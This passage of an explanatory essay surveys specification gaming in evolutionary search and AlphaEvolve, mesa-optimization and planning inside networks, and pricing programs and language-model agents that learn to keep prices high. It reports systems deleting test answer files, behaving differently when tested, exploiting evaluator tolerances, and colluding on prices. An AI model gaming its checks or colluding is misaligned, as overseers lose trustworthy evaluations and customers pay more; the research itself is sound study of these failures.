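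In American retail, by contrast, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found that nearly all the growth in output per worker in the 1990s came from more productive stores opening and less productive ones closing. Many of the new stores belonged to national chains and replaced independent shops. Selection among stores can therefore change an industry within a decade when successful chains copy their stores accurately. Chains also copy their mistakes. In the supermarket takeovers, every acquired store received a price list that took little account of its customers.

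## Search programs and search inside trained networks

Competition among firms tests methods and expands the profitable ones without anyone planning it. Engineers build the same kind of loop deliberately when they write an evolutionary search program. They decide what can vary and write the scoring rule, so anyone can read the objective in the code. These programs still produce results that their builders did not intend and sometimes thought impossible.

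### Vary, score, keep, repeat

Suppose a program has to decide who gets the five umbrellas. A candidate is a list of five names, and its score is the total value of an umbrella to the people named. The program starts with the five people who value an umbrella least, the sixth to the tenth, and this list scores £15. In each round it copies the list, replaces one name with another drawn at random from all ten, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as high as the original. Eventually the list is the first person's name five times, and the score stops improving at £50.

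Whoever wrote the scoring rule knew that nobody could have two umbrellas, but left this out of the rule. Of the 100,000 lists the program can build, only 30,240 name five different people, and the best of these is worth £40. Replacing anyone else with the first person always raises the score, so every run ends at the same useless list, which names the first person five times.

Larger programs keep a population of candidates and often combine parts of two to make a new one, but the loop is the same. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares it to breeding horses for speed. The scoring rule, or *fitness function*, takes the place of the breeder and scores candidates only on the criteria someone wrote into it.

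### A chip that used more than its wiring

The best-known case comes from electronics. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a chip whose cells a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits. The experiment used 100 cells in one corner of the chip, and configuring them took 1,800 bits. The circuit had to output one voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone.

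Telling the two tones apart would be easy with a clock or a timing component, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell passes a signal on in under five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson started with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output voltage. The score was essentially the difference between the average outputs for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 strings in the new generation came from parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 random mutations each.

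| Generation | What the best circuit did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Output a constant 5 volts, whatever the tone |
| 220 | Mostly copied the input |
| 650 | Mostly stayed high for 1 kHz, still copied 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches |
| 4,100 | Made no visible errors |

The run lasted 5,000 generations, or 250,000 trials of about five seconds each. If Thompson had tried 250,000 random strings instead, the best would typically have scored about 18 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. The loop didn't depend on drawing a good string at random, because each generation started from the partial successes of the last.

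To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson fixed cells at constant values and checked whether anything changed. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of those had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse. Fixing one of them seriously disrupted the circuit, although no other cell used its result. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

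A human designer would not have considered this, because designers treat the cells as logic gates that output 0 or 1. Each cell is a small group of transistors with continuously varying voltages, and designers follow strict rules that let them ignore this. The fitness function measured only the voltage at the output pin, so any physical effect that improved that voltage could survive.

The circuit therefore depended on its surroundings. It worked over the 10-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved, but began to make errors when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C. When he loaded the final population onto a different corner of the chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. In Flint's terms, the loop was the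 optimizing system, because the finished circuit could not adapt to new silicon by itself.

### An oscillator that picked up the radio

Thompson's circuit did what it was supposed to do, though by strange means. A later experiment at the same university sometimes produced circuits that did something else. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe Layzell's attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady signal, from ten transistors and a grid of programmable switches. Oscillators normally use a capacitor to set their timing, but Layzell wanted one that worked without a capacitor.

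In early trials, Layzell rewarded only oscillation, and the search made no progress because random networks of transistors almost never oscillate. Layzell then also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise, so that the search had circuits it could improve. Ten of the 20 runs then produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency.

Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably when Layzell examined them. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The fitness test sampled the output for only two milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough over that time to pass. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high input resistance that a receiver needs. In many of the non-oscillating circuits, the output voltage rose when someone held a hand nearby.

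Even the genuine oscillators depended on incidental details of their surroundings and components. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors in one with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30 per cent. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current was escaping through it.

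The reward for noise got the search started, but it also allowed the radios to be selected. A search needs to reward partial success, and it can get stuck on anything that earns the reward. Thompson had faced a similar difficulty. Scoring circuits only on whether the voltage was above or below a threshold had failed, because it gave no credit for small improvements. With a graded score, a plain wire from input to output could earn points through a quirk of the measurement, and the search got stuck there until Thompson recalibrated the score.

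Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could never have evolved a radio, because nobody would have thought to simulate the radio waves. They are right about radios, but simulations have their own gaps.

### Digital creatures and broken tests

Lehman and colleagues collected many examples. In 1994 the computer artist Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, scoring them on average speed over ten seconds. The creatures grew tall and stiff and fell over, which was a quicker way to gain speed than walking. In another project, Robert Feldt evolved software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Solutions with near-perfect scores appeared almost immediately. They applied so much force that the number overflowed and registered as zero, so the simulator recorded a very gentle landing.

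GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software and scores each repair by how many tests the repaired software passes. Given a broken sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the test compared a program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and after that every candidate received full marks.

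A worrying example for anyone who relies on testing comes from Charles Ofria's study of how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. Ofria wanted to stop the organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Each time a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them.

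Ofria changed the test inputs to match the normal environment. Organisms then evolved that performed the speed-boosting tasks at random, perhaps half the time, so some passed the test and copied faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each family line in the normal environment and removing any organism that copied faster than its ancestors. These organisms were short programs with no model of Ofria or of being tested, but selection against fast copying during the test was enough to favour programs that behaved differently there.

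These stories do not show how often evolutionary searches go wrong, because the editors picked 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. Some involve no loophole, only a search that did better than anyone expected. Lehman and colleagues still think a mismatch between the score and the intention is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people. Researchers often closed the loopholes they found, but not always. A search for low-energy forms of carbon put all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists corrected their energy model, the search broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

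### AlphaEvolve

Thompson's loop changed bits at random, whereas newer systems use a language model to make the changes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced one such system for evolving computer programs. The system picks some of the better programs, puts them into a prompt, and has Google's Gemini models write new versions. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the scores determine which programs appear in later prompts.

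Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain why searching among programs instead of answers can help. Suppose we want a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles and no loops of four. The ordinary method adds or removes one link at a time and often gets stuck at a messy network that no single change improves. A short program can describe the best network but probably not most of the messy ones, so a search through programs tends to avoid them.

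But calling a language model is slow, and a computer can test a huge number of networks in the time one call takes. Georgiev and colleagues therefore mostly used a *search mode*, in which every program in the population is itself a search method. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far, and is scored on the best answer it finds. Programs that explore widely tend to win early on, and those that make fine adjustments tend to win later.

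According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Gómez-Serrano said an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, whereas the team needed a day or two, though they were not experts in many of the fields. Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, fewer than a method from 1969 required, and a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

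AlphaEvolve later raised the lower bounds for five Ramsey numbers, which concern how large a party must be before it is certain to contain a group of mutual acquaintances or of mutual strangers. Báo Gia Lai's *AlphaEvolve của Google DeepMind vừa phá 5 kỷ lục về số Ramsey* lists the new bounds, each exactly one higher than the old. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a circuit so counterintuitive that Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, singled it out, and engineers built it into Google's next AI chips. The circuit recalls Thompson's, but the chip designers work under tighter rules. For an earlier AlphaEvolve circuit, they required proof that the new version computed the same function as the old one, so it could not rely on signals leaking between unconnected cells.

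Other groups have built similar systems. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. In Cognizant's *How a Self-Improving AI Agent Broke a Decade-Old Math Record* (2026), an agent built on Anthropic's Claude rewrote its own solver until it beat a 2011 record for packing 27 circles into a square by 0.023 per cent.

### How much of this is evolution

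The final score doesn't show where an improvement came from. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 100-round runs of four AlphaEvolve-style systems on mathematical problems and programming contests. The best program was typically only four to six generations from the starting program. Most of the effort went into branches that contributed nothing to that program, and about 30 per cent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

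Much of the progress came from tuning the numbers in programs. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems, kept their structure, and adjusted their numbers with a standard method, using only 24 trials per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best result of the whole run. In one case, the full run had scored 0.521 and the tuned program scored 0.886.

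They also returned to 36 moments when a run had found a new best program, and gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its typical new program achieved 76 per cent of the original score. Much of the optimization therefore seems to come from the language model, which learned from an enormous amount of human code before the run began. Thompson's random mutations did not draw on any such training, which may be partly why that search needed thousands of generations. The study did not include AlphaEvolve, and longer runs or stronger models could give different results.

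### What the human-written evaluator contributes

Users of AlphaEvolve supply a description of the problem, a simple starting program and the evaluator, which defines success. Writing the evaluator is much of the work. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. A score based on the distances between cylinders made the search faster and took it further than a count of touching pairs.

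They also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon". When a condition had to hold along a whole curve but the evaluator checked it only at certain points, the search would find curves that broke the condition between those points. Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians, gives another example in the blog post *math discovery at scale*. The task was to find a polygon in which every corner has four others at equal distance from it. The evaluator allowed for tiny rounding errors, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, where the differences in distance fell within that allowance.

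Google Cloud's customer guidance *Reward hacking prevention* warns that if breaking a rule only lowers the score, the search may still favour solutions that break it. Suppose the best delivery schedule that obeys the law on drivers' hours scores 70, while an illegal one scores 100 before a penalty of 20. The illegal schedule wins by ten points. Doubling the penalty would put the legal schedule ahead, but an illegal schedule that scored 115 before the penalty would still beat it. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends giving programs that fail basic checks a score such as −100,000, so that the search discards them.

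People contribute more to these searches than the score. For one problem about sets of points in a finite geometry, AlphaEvolve found only mediocre constructions until the mathematicians told it how small a set was possible. It then improved immediately and eventually matched the best known size. Georgiev and colleagues report that experts in a problem's field always got much better results than other users. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering constraints they had never needed to state before.

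AlphaEvolve is a planned optimizer of the score its users write. It is also an unplanned optimizer of anything else that raises that score, such as a pile of nearly identical corners.

### When training produces a search

AlphaEvolve's search mode uses one search to produce others, but its users asked for those searches and can read their code. Training a neural network might produce a search that nobody asked for, stored in millions of numerical weights that nobody can read directly. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the training process, which adjusts the weights to improve a score, the *base optimizer*. If the resulting network searches through possible actions or plans for those that do well on some objective, it is a *learned optimizer*, or mesa-optimizer.

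The objective inside the network may differ from the one used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and its training score would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and red walls, an agent that had learned to look for red things would navigate skilfully to a wall instead of a door.

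Filan worries that engineers might train an optimizer without knowing it. This could happen because they write only the outer loop, the code for training, and reading that code will not reveal whether the trained network contains a search of its own.

Hubinger and colleagues suggested when training would favour such a network. They assumed that the base optimizer has a fixed amount of optimization power to spend, *P* bits, and that the network must handle *N* situations, each needing a different response. Building a search that supplies *x* bits in every situation costs *f*(*x*) bits. The rest goes into preparing responses one situation at a time, so each situation gets

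*x* + (*P* − *f*(*x*)) ÷ *N*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *P* is 100 and that *x* bits of search cost *x*² bits to build.

| Situations | Best amount of search | Bits per situation | Bits per situation with no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Prepared responses handle nearly everything when there are two situations, but with 20 or more it is best to devote all resources to search. The model is crude because it ignores similarities between situations. In reality, a good habit can work in many of them, so search is less necessary than the table implies.

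The paper adds other conditions. Training that prefers simple networks may favour search, since a short search procedure can replace a long list of habits. A network also needs enough capacity to hold the procedure, and a memory helps it work through several steps. Penalising slow networks should discourage search. Giving the network a ready-made search program may also discourage it from learning one, since it then has less need to. Hubinger and colleagues stressed in 2019 that these conditions were very poorly understood.

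### Search or memory

A network can play well without searching if training has taught it good responses to recognise and repeat. For *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind had the chess engine Stockfish evaluate moves from 10 million chess games, then trained a network to predict those evaluations. The network played by choosing the move with the best predicted evaluation, without any program exploring what might follow. It reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games.

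Most of the positions the chess network met were new, so it had not simply memorised them. Training had compressed the results of Stockfish's earlier searches into a faster computation. The network may still search internally, even without a search program around it. To find out, researchers have to look for candidate moves or plans in its internal activity and check whether it uses them. Better performance with more time also suggests search, since a stored response would not improve.

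### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner may make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play it using only rewards, with no planning program and no simulator in which to try out moves. The network processes its internal state several times before each move, and it solved more puzzles when they gave it extra processing steps before its first move.

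In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied this kind of network using *linear probes*, simple formulas trained to extract a particular fact from a network's activity. For each square of the warehouse, the probes extracted the network's prediction of whether it would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed a route for each box. The routes were often incomplete or wrong at first and became more accurate as the network ran.

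A probe may pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans. In puzzles built with a short route and a long one, they added activity that marked the long route as the plan, and the network usually took the long route. The plans also appeared at about the same stage of training as the network began to benefit from extra time.

Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues studied a similar network and noticed that it sometimes paced in circles before starting a difficult puzzle. Making it wait at the start removed many of these circles, so it seems to have learned to pace to gain time. Their *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traced part of the mechanism. Some of the network's connections extend a route forwards from a box, and others extend one backwards from a target. Where routes compete, the one with stronger activity tends to survive,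 and activity fades along routes that lead nowhere.

This is close to what Hubinger and colleagues described, because the network generates options, something in it rates them, and the ratings affect what it does. Unlike a textbook search, it plans for each box separately instead of considering the warehouse as a whole. Its objective concerns only the boxes.

### Looking ahead in chess

The chess program Leela Chess Zero combines a network that suggests moves with an ordinary search program that explores their consequences. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone, using difficult puzzles in which the best move makes sense only because of what follows.

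The researchers changed a position slightly so that the best move no longer worked, then copied the network's activity at one square from the changed position into the original. This usually had little effect, but when the square was the one the player would move to after the opponent's reply, the network often gave the right first move a lower probability. In positions with one clearly best line, a probe could also predict that later move from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy.

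That is evidence of looking ahead along one line of moves, but a search requires comparing several lines, and Jenner and colleagues did not claim to have found such a comparison. Diogo Cruz's 2025 follow-up found signs that the network considers alternative lines and can process information about moves up to seven ahead, though how it does so varies greatly with the position.

### Language models

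A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, but there is evidence that it can plan ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". It normally wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green".

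The model had chosen an ending and then wrote the line to lead to it. But choosing between two candidate rhymes is a very small search, and the experiment did not show how the model made the choice.

Other models do not always plan ahead. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, wrote the same kind of couplet by improvising. On programming tasks it planned inconsistently, even on similar problems. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen found that larger Qwen models planned more than smaller ones. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". In couplets, though, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead.

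Reasoning models can also search in the text they write, by writing out an attempt, checking it and trying another if it fails. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues studied how training encourages this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025). They trained two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, on a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, and rewarded correct answers. The Qwen model, which already tended to check its work and go back after a mistake before this training, improved much more than the Llama model.

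Gandhi and colleagues showed Llama examples of checking and backtracking before rewarding it for correct answers, and it then improved about as much as Qwen. This happened even when every example ended in a wrong answer, so Llama cannot have gained by memorising solutions. It had learned a way of searching, which the reward then strengthened.

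## Pricing and recommendation programs that act on people and rivals

A rival may react tomorrow to the price a pricing program charges today, and the posts a recommendation program shows can affect what its users click on later. A Sokoban network's moves, by contrast, don't affect the puzzles it gets next, however well it plans. Pricing and recommendation programs are narrow, since one outputs a number and the other a ranking. But when such a program learns from data that its own outputs have influenced, training can reward those outputs for their effect on the rival or the user, even if the designers thought the program was only responding to them.

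### Two programs in one market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two simple pricing programs into a simulated market and let them learn by trial and error. Each program sold one product, which cost 1 to make, and chose among 15 prices from about 1.43 to 1.97. Customers could buy either product or neither. If the two prices are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first firm sells

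e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) ÷ (e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1)

When both firms maximise their current profit given the other's price, each charges about 1.47 and earns 0.223 per period. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.337 on each. Any price above 1.47 is *supracompetitive*, meaning higher than competition would produce. Such prices are hard to sustain because a firm can initially earn more by undercutting its rival. A firm that drops from 1.93 to 1.65 while its rival stays at 1.93 raises its profit for that period from 0.34 to 0.41 and cuts its rival's to 0.19.

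The programs used *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of estimates. Each entry estimates the total future profit from charging a particular price, given the two prices in the previous period. With 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 possible new ones, the table has 3,375 entries. After each period the program updates one of them:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best estimate for the next period)

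Here *α*, the weight on new experience, was 0.15 in the main experiment, and *δ*, the weight on the future, was 0.95. Suppose an entry is 5.00, the price has just earned 0.30, and the best estimate for the next period is 5.40. The new estimate is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.40), or about 5.06. The last term gradually makes the entry for a price reflect how the rival reacts to it.

At first the programs chose prices at random, but they did so less and less often, and after a million periods less than 2 per cent of the time. A session ended when neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 consecutive periods. The programs started with no information about demand, had no instruction to collude, and could communicate only through their prices.

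Over 1,000 sessions, profits averaged about 0.32 per period, 85 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Other learning settings gave results between 70 and 90 per cent. The figure fell to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

Each program is designed to maximize its own profit, but together they form an unplanned optimizer of something close to their joint profit. When one firm had lower costs, maximizing joint profit would have required it to expand at the other's expense, but the programs settled on prices that gave the less efficient firm a disproportionate share of the gain.

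### Forcing one program to cut its price

A program might keep its price high because a cut would provoke retaliation, or because it has never learned that a cut would raise its profit. Economists usually use the word *collusion* only for the first case. To distinguish the two, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, forced one program to cut its price for one period, and then let both programs go back to setting prices as they had learned to.

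When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program lowered its price to about 1.54 in the next period, almost regardless of the size of the forced cut. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The program that had been forced to cut lost 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profits on average and was worse off in more than 95 per cent of cases.

If the rival had failed to learn to compete, there would have been no reason to expect a reaction, and the forced cut would have brought in customers at little cost. Both programs also responded to a small forced cut by charging even less than the cut price. This makes sense as a punishment, but a system that was only returning to its resting point would not do it.

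Calvano and colleagues also ran programs that could not benefit from punishment. When they lowered the discount factor *δ* to 0.35, so that future losses counted for little, the profit gain fell to 16 per cent. Programs with no memory of past prices also gained little. A gain of about 12 per cent could arise just because the exact competitive price was not among the 15 available.

In 92 per cent of sessions, the trained programs returned to their usual prices from all 225 possible pairs of starting prices. The two programs together therefore meet Flint's definition of an optimizing system, as price adjustment did in the flour market, but here the target is a price that harms customers.

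### Genuine or spurious

Some learning programs reach high prices without punishing rivals. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (*Algorithmic collusion*, 2023) call this *spurious* collusion and trace one source of it to the way programs explore. They used a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and customers willing to pay up to 2. Programs without memory cannot punish rivals, so competition should bring the price down almost to 1.

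With random exploration, the memoryless programs settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. In another common method, the program makes no random choices and starts with profit estimates that are far too high. It tries a price, earns less than estimated, lowers the estimate for that price and tries another. It may therefore abandon a low price after a bad result and never return to it, even when the rival has since changed its behaviour and the low price would do well. Programs of this kind settled far above cost. Forced price cuts confirmed the difference, because patient programs that remembered past prices and explored at random punished the cuts, while the memoryless programs with high starting estimates did not.

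Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study another possible mistake, in which sellers ignore their rivals' prices when setting their own. In one of their markets, a seller's average sales are 2.5 minus its own price plus 0.4 times the rival's price. With no production costs, the competitive price is 1.56 and the price that maximises joint revenue is 2.08. Suppose a seller looks only at its own prices and sales, and the two sellers' prices have always risen and fallen together. A price rise of 1 will then appear to reduce sales by only 0.6, because the rival's rise offsets part of the loss. The best price will seem to be 2.08, the price a cartel would choose, even though neither seller plans to punish the other.

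The seller would learn that sales really fall by 1 if it ran enough independent experiments with its price. Wu and Zeevi proved that sellers who ignore rivals' prices reach the competitive price if they keep experimenting, but can settle anywhere in a continuous range of prices if their experiments fade too quickly. They also found that a seller who tracks rivals' prices earns more than one who doesn't. Ignoring rivals is therefore not a dependable way to keep prices high.

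den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, doubt that even the original Q-learning result was genuine. In a simplified version with two prices, they found that the programs did not systematically learn to punish, and that many high prices had no punishment behind them. They also showed that strategies without punishment can produce the same fall and recovery after a forced cut.

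They also objected that the programs learn too slowly. With one typical group of settings, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, which would take 97 years if firms changed their prices every hour. Under the programs' own objective, with *δ* at 0.95, if profit is steady, everything earned after the first 100 periods counts for only 0.6 per cent of the total, so it hardly matters where prices end up. Calvano and colleagues had acknowledged that speed was an open question, but noted that prices start to rise much earlier and that firms could train their programs in advance.

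The criticism of the price pattern is good, but the original case also rested on other evidence. The forced price cuts lost money, and in about half the sessions each program's learned strategy was the best possible response to the other's. In the rest, the shortfall was tiny on average. These results are hard to explain as a failure to learn. However, the programs had learned to punish price rises as well as cuts, which the 2023 paper describes as puzzling.

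### German petrol stations

Firms rarely disclose their pricing software, and researchers cannot observe how a petrol station's neighbour would have acted under different conditions. But Germany publishes petrol prices, so economists and rival stations can see each change. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017.

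The researchers had to infer which petrol stations had adopted algorithmic pricing. Two of them, Clark and Ershov, explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) that they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to the oil price and to the weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four behaviours changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

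Stations that adopted the software might have been raising their margins anyway, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. This captures the part of adoption that comes from head office, which is less likely to depend on local conditions.

Adopting pricing programs raised fuel stations' margins by about 15 per cent overall, but had no such effect at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins increased only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where none had. An earlier working paper by Assad had put the increase at 28 per cent in markets with two stations, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Because the margin is only part of the price of a litre, the price drivers paid rose by much less than 40 per cent.

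The results point to weaker competition. If the software had only been better at predicting demand, we would expect stations with no local rivals to gain too, and a station that was the only adopter in its market to gain something. Once every station in a market had adopted the software, a station was more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the punishment in the simulations, although the records don't show what would have happened without the threat of punishment.

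The data also cannot show whether neighbouring stations used the same software. If they did, one supplier might have coordinated their prices without any of its programs learning to punish. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) found related evidence in electricity markets, where battery owners can let outside companies bid for them. Local bids moved together more closely in regions where fewer companies controlled more of the bidding. The paper also cites work on rental housing in which a shared pricing program took account of competitors' profits.

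People can decide not to use such programs. In the laboratory experiments of *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants chose whether to adopt one. Prices were higher at first when participants had to hand over full control, but prices and adoption declined as they gained experience. According to the paper, these results may be a lower bound on the risk, because real firms would be more eager to adopt a program they believed would keep prices high.

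### Language models as price setters

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, because they start with a lot of knowledge about markets. Fish and colleagues put GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used and told them to maximise long-run profit. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, reports that their prices rose above the competitive level within 300 periods, though nobody had mentioned collusion or retaliation.

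The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Agents told not to undermine profitability often earned profits close to the monopoly level. Agents encouraged to explore, and told that a lower price can increase sales, set significantly lower prices. Fish and colleagues also went back to earlier points in completed runs and replaced the agents' notes with text about avoiding a price war. The agents then charged more, so the notes affected their prices.

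Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same difference between the two versions, but a weaker overall effect. With the first version, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was below the competitive level. A warning in the instructions reduced the high prices but did not eliminate them. Charging the agents expected damages brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a new seller that acted at random lowered them further.

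What an agent sees and the form of its answer can matter as much. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents sustained high prices if they saw the full history of both firms' prices and named one price each period. Agents moved towards competitive prices when they faced one another if they saw a summary of their own profits and only occasionally gave probabilities for different prices. The full history makes a shared high price easy to recognise and maintain. With the summary, a failed attempt at a high price just makes that price less likely next time.

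### Whether anything enforces the high prices

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, applied the forced price cut to language models. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared the rival's next price in the copy with the rival's price in the original.

Even a firm that cares only about current profit will partly follow a rival's price cut. If both charge 1.81 and the rival drops to 1.63, the firm would drop to roughly 1.74. When Tran and Yu forced one program to cut its price, competing Q-learning programs more than matched it, cutting theirs by about 1.3 times as much.

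Of nine language-model agents given instructions but no special training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched them in full, but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Many of the other agents seemed to follow simple rules about numbers. When Tran and Yu multiplied all the money amounts by ten, prices moved relative to the competitive and monopoly levels in six of seven tests. This rescaling should make no difference to agents playing an equilibrium, whether competitive or collusive.

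The agents' statements were a poor guide to their behaviour. Several mentioned price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. Fish and colleagues had interpreted an agent's tendency to follow its rival's previous price as a sign of punishment. Tran and Yu found the same tendency in an agent told to care only about the current period. Such an agent has no reason to punish its rival.

Tran and Yu's training experiments show most clearly why the forced cut is useful. They trained copies of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different opponents. One opponent always copied the model's last price, and the model learned to keep its price high. Another often undercut it, and the model learned to match the cuts. When Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself, both pairs charged twice their cost and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit, so nobody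 could have distinguished the pairs by their prices or profits. But when one model in each pair was forced to cut its price by 10 per cent, its partner in the first pair ignored the cut, which made it profitable, while its partner in the second pair matched the cut, which made it lose money.

The enforcement was also fragile. It appeared in only four of nine training runs, and price cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable. A deeper price war would have earned the model more against the opponent that undercut it, but the model almost never tried one, so training had nothing to reinforce. When Tran and Yu inserted price wars into the training, the model learned to wage them, but mostly in situations similar to the inserted ones.

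Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that high prices harm customers whatever process produces them, so regulators should look at prices first. They are right about the harm, but the remedy can depend on the process. If nothing enforces the high prices, one seller experimenting with lower ones may be enough to bring them down. If the others punish price cuts, the experiment will lose money and the seller will probably give it up.

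### Markets with different agents

Keppo and colleagues tested how much these results depend on the sellers being alike. They used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and told some to maximise long-term profit and others to consider only the short term.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
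| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program still learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

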